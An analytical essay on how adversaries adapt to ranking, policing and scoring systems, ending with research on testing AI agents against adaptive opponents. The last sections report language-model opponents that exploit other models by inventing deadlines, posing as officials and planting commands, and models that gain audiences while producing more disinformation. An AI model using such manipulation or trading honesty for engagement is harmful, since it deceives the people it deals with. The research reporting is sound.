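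Engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking. Suppose half the users tolerate almost no clickbait and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. Creators aim at one group or the other, and because each can expect to win fewer users, they put less effort into quality. Average engagement is about 0.41 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking. A test on existing posts would wrongly favour engagement ranking, because it always produces the most engagement from a fixed set of posts.

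The model also predicts that better posts will carry more clickbait, because creators must offset clickbait with quality. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this in a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds. Angrier tweets had more "favorites", but the correlation was only 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. Favorites are a doubtful measure of quality, since an angry tweet could get more of them without being better.

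A real site can't rank by quality as the model does, because it can't observe quality directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest asking some users what they thought of a post, which would give a noisy measure of its quality.

### When creators specialise

Users also differ in what they enjoy. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) study when creators cater to different tastes and when they all make the same kind of content. Their model has no clickbait, so the content that gets recommended is also the content the user values.

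In a simple example, half the users care only about comedy and half only about drama. A film with an amount x of comedy and y of drama costs (x² + y²)^(β/2) to make, where β determines how steeply costs rise. A pure comedy with x = 1 costs 1. Adding an equal amount of drama doubles the possible audience and multiplies the cost by 2^(β/2), so the cost also doubles if β is 2. If β is 4, the cost quadruples while the audience only doubles, so making one film for everybody no longer pays.

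For two equal groups of users, creators specialise once β exceeds

2 / (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two groups' tastes. The threshold is 2 for the comedy and drama fans, whose tastes are at right angles. It rises to 4 at 60 degrees, and if everyone has the same taste, creators never specialise. The number of creators makes no difference to the threshold.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the equilibrium in this case has either a single genre or infinitely many, so creators who specialise choose among different blends of comedy and drama rather than splitting into one camp for each. They also show that creators make no profit when everyone works in one genre but can profit when they specialise, because fewer rivals compete for each audience.

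Creators who adapt to the ranking may therefore serve users better, by making comedies for comedy fans. A company can also encourage this through how it pays creators. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) simulated a platform where all creators could use the same AI model, which served people with unusual tastes badly. Changing the payment rule drew many creators back to making original work for those people.

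### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in internal documents that the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

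Facebook measured success in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook multiplied these points according to how close the people were to each other. Tests that August showed that users spent less time on the site, as Facebook had expected. But the decline in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

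Publishers noticed which posts scored well on Facebook. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018.

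Political parties told Facebook's researchers that its new ranking rewarded negative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and blamed the ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to make them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

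This is direct evidence of adaptation, because the parties were describing their own posts and motives, but it is weak. The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate, and a party that has become nastier may prefer to blame an algorithm. Outside measurements don't settle the matter. Insults and threats on public Spanish pages about social and political debate rose 43% over the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalonia, but those clashes would have made people angry anyway. In the United States, researchers found a shift that favoured Republican groups towards the end of 2018, but they cautioned that they couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

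Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook caused the divisions, but the company's own data scientists had claimed only that its approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, conceded more, saying that people will exploit any optimization in some way and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage.

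In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen, a harm the points didn't measure. Facebook's data scientists later focused on a part of the formula that promoted posts likely to attract comments and shares as they were reshared from user to user. Early tests showed that reducing its weight for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change widely if it meant losing many points. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on comments and shares for political content.

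Hagey and Horwitz report no evidence on whether publishers and parties then became more civil. The new formula promoted false content less, so less of it would have spread even if publishers and parties had kept posting exactly as before.

### Search spam and lists that rank their own author first

Google has changed its rules repeatedly as spammers have changed their methods. Since 2024 it has banned "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the policy applies whether AI, people or both write the pages. A rule against AI text alone would have left spammers free to hire cheap writers. Early reports suggested that a spam update in August 2026 mainly caught mass-produced AI pages (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*).

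Many people now read an AI-written answer with a few links instead of a list of search results. Companies want those answers to mention them, and a popular way to achieve this is to publish a "best of" list with their own product at the top. Peec AI, a firm that tracks how brands appear in AI search, examined 232,000 citations of software lists between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11% went to lists that ranked their publisher first. The share stayed steady for 12 weeks, so the AI search services did not seem to be correcting for it. ChatGPT cited such lists about a third as often as Google's AI Mode.

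On 15 May 2026 Google stated that its spam policies also cover AI answers, although PPC Land (2026) points out that this clarified existing rules without adding new ones. Lily Ray, a search consultant, compared Google's AI answers to 100 "best" queries on three dates between April and June. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray (2026) warns companies that ranking themselves first in their own "best" lists could help their rivals. In *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, Rijo (2026) reports that citations of these lists in Google's answers fell by 38%. When an answer did use one, it left out the company that wrote it 83% of the time.

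If those figures hold more widely, a company that publishes such a list is often paying to advertise its competitors, and its best response is to stop. If companies did stop, the changed rule would have improved the supply. But the figures cover only Google's behaviour. Counting the new lists that appear each month would show whether companies have stopped.

Moderators on Reddit and editors on Wikipedia have noticed a flood of promotional material aimed at AI search, according to 404 Media. *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google widened its guidelines in October 2026 to cover a new category of spam in user-generated content. Companies seem to have shifted promotion from their own websites to sites they don't own, though they may have been posting on forums all along. Google can demote a company's own website, but planted comments are hard to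 police because they sit among honest ones on sites that users value. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why enforcement at the source is difficult.

### What writing for AI search achieves

Creators can also misjudge what a system rewards. Consultants tell companies to add question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes and machine-readable labels to their pages. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) tested this advice on 468,037 citations from 158,099 answers, collected from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. In their main dataset, which covers American home internet, pages with question-and-answer blocks had 18.1% more citations than others. When they compared pages on the same website, those with the blocks had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.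 Websites that get more citations for other reasons also use more of these blocks, which makes the blocks look effective.

Pages that more closely matched the questions people ask had more citations. When a page's best paragraph matched a question better by one standard deviation, the page had 15.5% more. All the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, whereas retrieval by ChatGPT's own search explained 32%. Much of the work that companies put into their pages therefore probably gains them nothing, but answering the question does seem to help, and it may help readers too.

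In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) rewrote pages using published methods, such as adding statistics or a more authoritative tone, and tested whether a language model then cited them earlier. Most methods had little effect, and moving a page up the list of sources that the model reads worked much better. The gains shrank as more pages used the same method, since one page can only move up if another moves down. If every publisher pays for rewriting and the order barely changes, publishers lose money with little benefit to readers.

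Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when publishers keep adapting. Their experiment covered six areas, including retail, news and debate, with 20 questions in each. It repeated these steps for 20 rounds:

1. One language model ranked the five to ten pages that competed to answer each question.
2. A program found the five features, such as length or the number of statistics, that best distinguished the top 10% of pages from the rest.
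3. A second model rewrote about 29% of the other pages to look more like the winners.
4. In every fifth round, a third model scored the pages for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The link between a page's resemblance to the winners and its quality weakened in all six areas. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, it fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for general web questions, but by only 0.02 for books. In three areas, Gao and colleagues also rewrote pages towards random features. The link then weakened less or not at all, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the result.

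The winning features were a weak sign of quality from the start and became a weaker one. The pages mostly didn't get worse, though, and those in retail improved. The ranking model stayed the same throughout, whereas Google keeps revising its rules.

### Language models that compete for audiences

Publishers can also use AI to write, which could speed up adaptation. *RLRF* (2025) trained language models on feedback from a ranking system, and these models outperformed models that were only prompted with instructions and examples. Earlier research had found that prompted models did about as well as human publishers in a single round.

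Some models also seem better at attracting attention than others. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), AI agents with different personalities posted on a simulated social network. The underlying model explained 10.2% of the variation in engagement when two models competed, and 31.7% when more than two did. If creators copy whoever does best, one company's model could end up writing a large share of what a site shows.

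*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them less honest. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of texts, and El and Zou trained the models on the chosen texts. In one version, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each text.

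With that extra training, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the time, both with the simulated customers and in 925 choices by real people. The share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, though often from a low base.

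The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, trained with a different method, so the trade-off is less clear-cut than the abstract suggests.

Llama's social media posts were the exception. They became more popular while the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so gaining an audience doesn't always require disinformation. The simulated users saw only the posts and not the news article behind them, so they had little chance to reward accurate posts.

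## Choosing objectives that allow for the response

A principal who expects adversaries to adapt can change the agent's instructions, how it is scored, or how hard it tries. Each change works better against some kinds of adaptation than others, and most lower the agent's score on its narrow objective.

### Random patrols

Suppose a company has one night guard for two warehouses. A gang could steal £10,000 of goods from warehouse A or £6,000 from warehouse B, but it gets nothing from whichever warehouse is guarded. The company posts the guard at A every night because all the past thefts were there. The gang watches for a few weeks and then robs B.

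The company could instead choose the guard's post at random each night. The table shows what the gang can expect to steal per attempt if it knows the odds but not where the guard will be that night.

| Share of nights at A | Expected theft from A | Expected theft from B | Loss when the gang picks the better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £0 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| 50% | £5,000 | £3,000 | £5,000 |
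| 62.5% | £3,750 | £3,750 | £3,750 |

The best schedule makes the two warehouses equally attractive to the gang, but it works only if the company sticks to it. When the draw sends the guard to B, guarding A will seem more sensible because the goods there are worth more. If the guard overrules the draw every time, the gang will learn that B is always unguarded.

Randomizing also makes the guard look worse on a simple measure, the average value of the goods guarded each night, which falls from £10,000 to £8,500.

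Random schedules deal with displacement between the places or times on the schedule, as the rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan did. They don't stop the gang from robbing a third warehouse that the guard never visits. They also do less about evasion, since a Chilean fish seller with a good hiding place can use it whichever day the inspectors come. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak note in a Cato Institute brief that random audits are preferable in theory when monitoring is costly and people can hide what they do. They add that evaluators still need to track the ways people find to get around the rules.

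### When predictable enforcement works better

Secrecy can spread a threat too thinly to deter anyone. Suppose the police have one patrol for ten stretches of road, and the fine for speeding is £200. If they keep the patrol's location secret, a driver who speeds faces an average fine of £20 on each stretch. Drivers who gain £10 from speeding will slow down everywhere, but drivers who gain £30 will speed everywhere. If the police announce the location, both groups will slow down there and speed on the other nine stretches. Secrecy therefore prevents more speeding by drivers who gain £10, while an announcement prevents more by those who gain £30.

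*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applies this reasoning to school exams. Pupils who find learning hard may not study at all if any given topic is unlikely to come up, so it is better to tell them exactly what the test requires.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives a starker example. Of 100 citizens, half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain of being caught. In each group, half have brown eyes and half have blue. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two groups apart. If they check people at random, all 50 potential criminals offend. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, only the 25 blue-eyed potential criminals offend.

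In their general model, a person who would gain x from a crime commits it if

x > pT

where p is the chance of a check and T is the penalty. Concentrating the checks helps when a little policing deters hardly anyone and a lot deters many. If each extra check deters fewer people than the last, the police should treat everyone alike. The best plan almost never needs more than two levels of policing.

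All this assumes that people can't easily leave the group the police are targeting, as when the police choose whom to check by eye colour. With the warehouses, announcing the guard's position would be a mistake, because the gang can walk to the other one.

Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders announced some of their speed checks in advance. They named a section of motorway and a six-hour period, but hid the camera so that drivers couldn't slow down just for it. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that the chance of passing a camera was 20–24% during these periods and under 2% otherwise. The announcements reduced the number of speeding drivers by 2% to 19%, depending on the road and the statistical model. The researchers concluded that the benefits of extra speeding tickets were close to their costs, but they used published research on speed to calculate the lives saved and did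 not count crashes.

A commuter can't easily put off a journey for six hours, so announced checks suit speeding better than burglary.

### Airport police and park rangers

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose where to put checkpoints and send dog patrols. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes ARMOR and a similar program that assigns air marshals to flights. Both programs model security as a Stackelberg game in which the defenders commit to a random schedule.

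The programs include how much each side values each target. In one example, an attacker gains 30 from a successful attack and loses 10 from a failed one, so the attacker expects to lose by attacking once the chance of meeting a patrol exceeds 75%.

Before ARMOR, the airport rotated its checkpoints with some random changes, but the police never used the same road two days running, a pattern an attacker could have noticed. In 2008, the first full year with ARMOR, checkpoints detected 30 drug offences, compared with four in the 15 months before its introduction. The number of checkpoints also varied, and Jain and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures. If the new schedule had deterred people from bringing drugs to the airport, detections could have fallen.

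In simulations, three dog patrols on ARMOR's schedule gave better protection than six that were equally likely to visit any terminal. But the simulated attacker followed the behavior built into ARMOR's model, and a real attacker might behave differently.

A controlled trial would be difficult. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, in *Security Applications*, cite secrecy, the ethics of giving some travellers weaker protection, and outside factors such as the number of planned attacks. Jain and colleagues point out that attackers respond to what they have observed over time. If the police alternated between the old and new schedules, attackers might behave differently than they would if either were permanent.

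*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) calls such systems one of the most successful real-world applications of game theory. That is a reasonable description of how widely security forces have adopted them, but the airport's figures don't show whether ARMOR prevented any attacks.

There is better evidence for PAWS, a program that predicts where poachers will set snares and plans ranger patrols. Xu, Gholami and colleagues tested its predictions in a Ugandan national park and a Cambodian wildlife sanctuary (*Stay Ahead of Poachers*, 2019). They sent rangers to high-, medium- and low-risk areas without telling them which was which. In the first Cambodian trial, rangers found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk squares, 5 of 40 medium-risk squares and none of 36 low-risk squares (each square was a kilometre across). The rangers removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month,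 compared with the usual 200 or 300.

These trials show that PAWS can predict where rangers will find snares. They did not test whether the patrols reduced poaching or just moved it elsewhere. The paper also reports a 30% average increase in snares detected when patrol plans allow for uncertainty, but that figure comes from model calculations rather than field trials.

PAWS gives rangers a point for each poaching attack they detect, so a patrol that deterred every poacher would score zero. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) likewise evaluates a Malaysian test of its patrol planner by the signs of human and animal activity that rangers found. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) proposes pilots that would measure snares found per kilometre patrolled. To find out whether poaching had fallen, rangers could search randomly chosen squares with equal effort inside and outside their usual patrol areas.

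### Ukraine's drone points

A principal can also change what the agent earns for each target as the adversary adapts. Ukraine does this in a scheme called ePoints. Military units upload videos of the Russian soldiers and equipment they hit, and analysts in Kyiv check the videos and award points. The units spend these on drones and other equipment in an online shop. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, says that 90–95% of fighting units take part.

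In The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency that created the scheme, says drones destroyed Russian equipment so quickly that Russian forces pulled it back from the front. The Russians relied more on small groups of infantry instead. Ukraine responded by raising the reward for killing soldiers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills* reports a much lower reward for tanks.

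| Report, in order of publication | Tank destroyed | Infantry soldier killed | Drone pilot killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 40 | 6, up from 2 | not given |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | 8 | not given | 25 |
| The Washington Post | not given | 12 | about 24 |

The full list of point values is secret, so these figures may not be entirely consistent, but a tank was once worth as much as 20 soldiers. If it still earns eight points, it is now worth less than one soldier. Point values can also reflect wider goals. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as much as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

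Fedorov says soldiers' motivation visibly changes when the values change. Ukrainian officials reported that drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in April 2026, and Fedorov said it was the fifth month in a row that Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilize. Ukraine is trying to reach the kind of crossover point the Americans sought in Vietnam, although Russia can replace its losses from a much larger population than the Viet Cong could.

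Independent analysts are more cautious. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, which tracks the war, told the Post that the casualty figures combine the dead with the wounded, some of whom may return to fight. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that the losses are preventing Russia from building up reserves, but that killing infantry won't be enough to win the war. Franz-Stefan Gady of the Center for a New American Security accepts that Russia is probably losing more men than it recruits, but says it "is not going to run out of manpower".

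This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the points. Ukraine doubled the reward for killing Russian soldiers in the autumn of 2025, when Russian losses usually rise because there is less foliage to hide in. Russia was also sending large numbers of infantry at Ukrainian positions.

Some units chase points in ways that do little for the war. A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and would attack an already disabled vehicle to earn more points. Stricter checks could stop this. The Post reports that units must now support each claim with at least two videos.

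Better checks on strikes would not correct the rewards. Pilots earn no points for a tank that Russia keeps far from the front for fear of drones, even though keeping it there is part of what the drones achieve. If the reward for tanks falls so low that pilots stop hunting them, Russia could bring them forward again, much as the fraudsters in the worked model returned to cards when the bank relaxed its filter. To set the reward well, Ukraine needs to know what Russia would do if the hunting stopped, which it can't learn from videos of strikes.

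Repricing also can't reward what nobody can film, such as an attack that Russia decided not to launch. Ukraine has been widening the list. According to *Updated e-Points system*, from its Ministry of Defence, snipers, mobile air-defence teams and army aviation can now earn points. Units also get a bonus for using unmanned systems in new ways, which may help them stay ahead of Russian evasion. But if Russia responds somewhere the list doesn't cover, the score won't reflect it until someone adds a category.

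### Scoring outcomes

A principal can score the result it wants, such as fewer attacks or lower total losses, instead of counting targets. That score can reflect displacement, evasion and backlash, as long as it covers the places and methods that adversaries turn to.

Outcome figures can mislead too. *Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012), a RAND study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, criticizes centralized, quantitative assessment of counterinsurgency campaigns. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2012), these assessments rely too heavily on aggregated data. For example, attacks may double in one district because insurgents are gaining strength, and in another because troops have entered a stronghold they used to avoid, but a national total adds the two increases together.

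A review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly notes that assessments have to show taxpayers how a war is going and help strategists decide what to do next. A national total may be enough for taxpayers, but strategists need to know why attacks rose in each district.

In Afghanistan, General McChrystal tried to direct his troops towards the wider goal. In a directive of July 2009, he told ISAF, "We will not win based on the number of Taliban killed". He ordered commanders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where they were likely to harm civilians, and accepted that this would put troops at greater risk.

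Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, conclude that troops adopted this approach. The number of civilians ISAF killed or wounded fell from about 0.04 to 0.02 per combat incident. The fall began in late May, when ISAF's command started to emphasize the problem, shortly before the directive. The comparison is over time and has no control group. Felter had also led the ISAF team that helped explain the policy to troops.

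Total civilian deaths rose sharply over the same year, because insurgents caused most of them. Felter and Shapiro think the limits on firepower probably contributed by protecting the Taliban as well as civilians. A commander judged only on the civilians ISAF harmed would have missed this, so even a humane outcome measure can be too narrow.

Principals can use outcomes to choose the rules that officers follow, even though they have good reason not to grade individual officers by outcomes. Outcomes are slow, noisy and hard to attribute to one agent, which is why principals adopt local scores.

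Suppose a police district has about 100 robberies a year, and a new patrol rule would prevent ten of them. If the police compared one district with the rule to one without it, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14 robberies, which would hide the effect. With 25 districts in each group, the rule would prevent about 250 robberies, while chance would typically produce a difference of only about 70. Real districts also differ in other ways, so the police should assign the rule at random. They should also choose districts far enough apart that robbers are unlikely to move between them. The trial would take a year, during which half the districts would go without a rule that may work.

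Local scores remain useful for quicker decisions. A bank's engineers can compare two versions of a filter by how much fraud they block, while a department responsible for total losses decides how strict the filter may be. An army can also track intermediate results such as civilian casualties per combat incident, which are available within weeks and which commanders can often trace to a particular unit.

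### Rewarding restraint

An agent sometimes serves its principal best by deliberately scoring below its maximum, as the bank's filter does at 70%. Restraint is especially useful against backlash, because more careful raids give people fewer reasons to join the other side.

Felter and Shapiro describe a battalion of US Marines in Helmand province that faced an angry crowd in January 2010 after a false rumour that American troops had defaced a Koran. People threw rocks and bricks, and several Marines suffered concussion. The rules allowed the Marines to use more force, but they held back, and the crowd eventually went home. In the following months the battalion was among the most successful in Afghanistan at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were. One case can't show that restraint led to the tips, but a unit judged by enemies killed would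 have received no credit for holding back.

Some ISAF leaders wanted to recognize such behaviour. The team that promoted the policy argued that "sometimes the most effective bullet is the bullet not fired". Nick Carter, the British general in charge of southern Afghanistan, proposed a medal for restraint, but the idea never won broad support.

Soldiers had reasons to dislike the policy. The army had trained and rewarded them for aggression, and restraint put them in immediate danger for benefits that might come later and to someone else. A platoon of Army Rangers came under fire from a thick-walled building, and one of them was badly wounded. They asked for a helicopter to fire a missile at the building, but their superiors refused and ordered them to withdraw. Another Ranger commander said his men complied with the policy partly because they feared a mistake would get their whole task force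 shut down.

Judging units by how few shots they fire would be a poor solution, because a unit that never leaves its base fires none. An army also can't judge commanders only on avoiding civilian deaths, because they might then refuse help to troops who need it. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in July 2010, kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but gave the safety of troops equal weight. He also forbade subordinate commanders from adding their own restrictions.

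A better approach is for officers to review cases in which a unit was entitled to fire but chose not to, and ask what the unit knew and what it expected to gain. This takes time and relies on honest accounts from people who were there. Longer postings might also help, because a unit that stays for a year can benefit from the tips its restraint earns. McChrystal said that the troops who understood the policy best had spent a long time in an area and dealt with its people.

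Felter and Shapiro expect restraint to help most where success depends on civilians' support and information, and less in a conventional war between armies. Even careful troops may gain little support if they defend a government that people consider corrupt.

Software is easier to restrain, because a bank can write a limit of 70% into its filter. But if the engineers who maintain it earn bonuses based on how much fraud it blocks, they will have a reason to argue for 75%.

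## Testing agents against opponents who adapt

A bank should cap its filter at 70% only if a stricter filter would drive fraudsters to something worse. The bank needs to know this before it installs the filter, but most tests of AI agents can't measure it. They are *fixed-opponent tests*, in which the adversary's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent under test. The adversary may be a file of last year's fraud, a list of known attacks or a scripted program. In an *adaptive-opponent test*, the adversary can observe the agent and change its own behaviour before anyone records the result.

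Fixed tests are cheap, and they give two versions of an agent the same cases, so developers can be fairly sure that a difference in score comes from the agent. But they only measure how well the agent copes with behaviour somebody has already seen or imagined.

### What a fixed opponent leaves out

*SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes three language-model agents that together build a fraud classifier. One summarizes a dataset, the next picks an algorithm and writes a training program, and the third revises the program up to 20 times. The researchers compared SAGE with five alternatives, including the work of three human data scientists, on five datasets. SAGE did better in 24 of the 25 comparisons.

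The card-payment data cover two days in September 2013. Chen and colleagues split each dataset at random, using 70% for training, 10% to choose between versions and 20% for the final test. The card thieves in the final test were therefore active on the same two days as those in the training data, and none had faced a SAGE classifier. Testing on payments from a later year would show how quickly the classifier goes out of date, but not how thieves respond to SAGE, because those thieves wouldn't have faced it either.

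SAGE uses a fairly broad score, which combines several measures and penalizes a classifier that misses too much fraud. In one run it rejected a version with a better balance between missed fraud and false alarms because that version caught only 72% of the fraud, below the 75% minimum. But every part of the score comes from the same fixed records, so none of it can reflect fraud that moves elsewhere. Chen and colleagues call fraud "adversarial and non-stationary", but they don't discuss this limitation. The limitations they do discuss are that SAGE builds a single model rather than combining several and that it ignores links between accounts.

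Security tests of AI agents often try a defence against only one unchanging attack strategy. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviews 116 papers and criticizes this "oblivious adversary assumption". Defences for language models that stop known attacks typically do worse against attackers who can adapt to them. Chu asks researchers to report results against both fixed and adaptive attackers, and how often a defence blocks legitimate activity. A defence that stops 95% of attacks is of little practical use if it also blocks 40% of legitimate requests.

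A test can use a live, talkative opponent and still be a fixed-opponent test. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained language models to deal with outsiders on a user's behalf, for example to negotiate a rent without revealing the user's budget. During training, another model played the outsider and tried to work out the user's secrets from the agent's reply. The agent's reward was

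R = U − 0.5L

where U, from 0 to 1, is how far the reply advanced the user's task, and L is the share of the secrets that the outsider could recover, weighted by how damaging each one was.

Huang and colleagues' training method cut one model's leakage from 37% to about 6%, while its task score rose from 58% to 63%. They call the method adversarial, but the model that played the outsider did not learn during training. When they replaced it with a different model, the two agents they tested kept more than 80% of their reduction in leakage. This is good evidence that the agents had not just learned to handle one particular opponent, but the new opponent had not adapted to the agents either.

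Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their agents against opponents who adapt. In their tests the outsider asks only once, while a real landlord who got no answer about the budget could rephrase the question or piece together hints from several replies. The trained agents still give such hints. For example, in a dispute over a credit report, the other side asked about timing, and the agent volunteered that its client was about to apply for a mortgage. The researchers suggest replaying one scenario over several turns and recording leakage after each, which would show whether the agent reveals more under repeated questioning.

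Researchers had learned much earlier that strong average results can hide weaknesses. By 2013 image classifiers did well on ordinary photographs, but researchers could make them mislabel a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, by steering it into positions it misjudged. The opponent was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. An amateur then learned a similar strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

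### Exploitability

Game theorists measure this weakness by an agent's *exploitability*. It compares the agent's loss to an opponent who knows its strategy and plays a best response with the loss that the safest possible strategy would allow. If L(π, a) is the loss when the agent uses strategy π and the opponent chooses a, then

exploitability of π = (largest L(π, a) over all a) − V

where V is the smallest loss that any strategy can guarantee.

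In the earlier night guard example, £10,000 of goods are at risk in warehouse A and £6,000 in B. In a fixed-opponent test based on past thefts, the gang would keep going to A.

| Guard's schedule | Loss if the gang keeps trying A | Loss if the gang picks the better target | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | £0 | £6,000 | £2,250 |
| Half the nights at A | £5,000 | £5,000 | £1,250 |
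| 62.5% of nights at A | £3,750 | £3,750 | £0 |

The most exploitable schedule scores best on the fixed test. The safest schedule has zero exploitability, meaning that the gang gains nothing further by studying the guard, but it still loses £3,750.

This definition suits zero-sum games, where *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) likewise holds that a robust agent should do well against any opponent. If interests conflict only partly, the response that benefits the adversary most may not be the one that hurts the principal most, so a test should record both the adversary's gain and the principal's loss. Tests also tend to understate exploitability, because testers can't check every response outside small examples, and a stronger opponent than the best one they find might do more damage.

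### Opponents who learn from profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, searched for such opponents in four economic games. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) In each game, a language model under test, the target, faced an opponent who wanted to earn as much as possible:

- In the bargaining game, the players divide 100 points, and a deal costs each of them 30.
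- In the auction, an item is worth 30 to each of two bidders. The higher sealed bid wins, and the winner pays it.
- In the trade, a seller whose costs are 40 negotiates with a buyer to whom the service is worth 80.
- In the public project, the players make secret contributions to something that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. They get their money back if the total falls short.

The players could exchange messages for up to ten turns. Except in the auction, both ended with zero if they reached no deal or the project failed.

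OpenAI's GPT-5.2 always played the opponent. The baseline version knew only the rules and its aim. It could respond to the target's messages during a game, but it had learned nothing from earlier games. Wang and colleagues then produced a learned opponent for each target:

1. A program wrote several variations on the opponent's instructions.
2. The opponent played sample games with each variation against the unchanged target.
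3. The program kept the variations that earned the most and varied them again.
4. After repeating this, it chose the most profitable variation.

Profit was the only feedback. Nobody gave the opponent a list of attacks or judged its messages.

Both versions then played 20 new games against each of six targets. The table gives the opponent's profit per game, averaged over the targets.

| Game | Baseline opponent | Learned opponent | Profit above which the target must be losing |
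|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 21.1 | 54.0 | 40 |
| Auction | 9.1 | 24.2 | not applicable |
| Trade | 23.6 | 46.7 | 40 |
| Public project | 17.5 | 42.3 | 40 |

In three of the games, a deal creates at most 40 points between the two players. An opponent who takes more than that leaves the target worse off than if it had refused. In the auction, a losing bidder pays nothing, but an average profit of 24 on an item worth 30 means the targets usually let the item sell for a very low price.

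The baseline test alone would also have made the six targets look alike. In the bargaining game, the baseline opponent earned between 20 and 22 points from each. The learned opponents earned 39 points from GPT-5.2 and 65 from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, although the baseline results for those two differed by only a quarter of a point.

Even the 39 points, just under the threshold of 40, involved a failure, because GPT-5.2 lost an average of 13 points a game as the target. The two figures would be consistent if it refused a deal in about a third of the games and lost about 20 points in each of the others.

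The learned opponents made the target lose points by inventing deadlines, posing as officials and misdescribing the rules. Wang and colleagues say the opponents relied mainly on negotiating tactics rather than on commands planted in their messages, but several of the paper's groups of tactics consist of such commands.

The researchers next had each target summarize its worst games as a short set of rules, which they added to its instructions. In the bargaining game, the targets had lost an average of between 2 and 25 points. With the rules, they gained an average of between 2 and 9 against the same opponents. A target that always reached a deal with the baseline opponent would have kept 18 to 20 points, so the rules stopped the losses but did not restore normal earnings.

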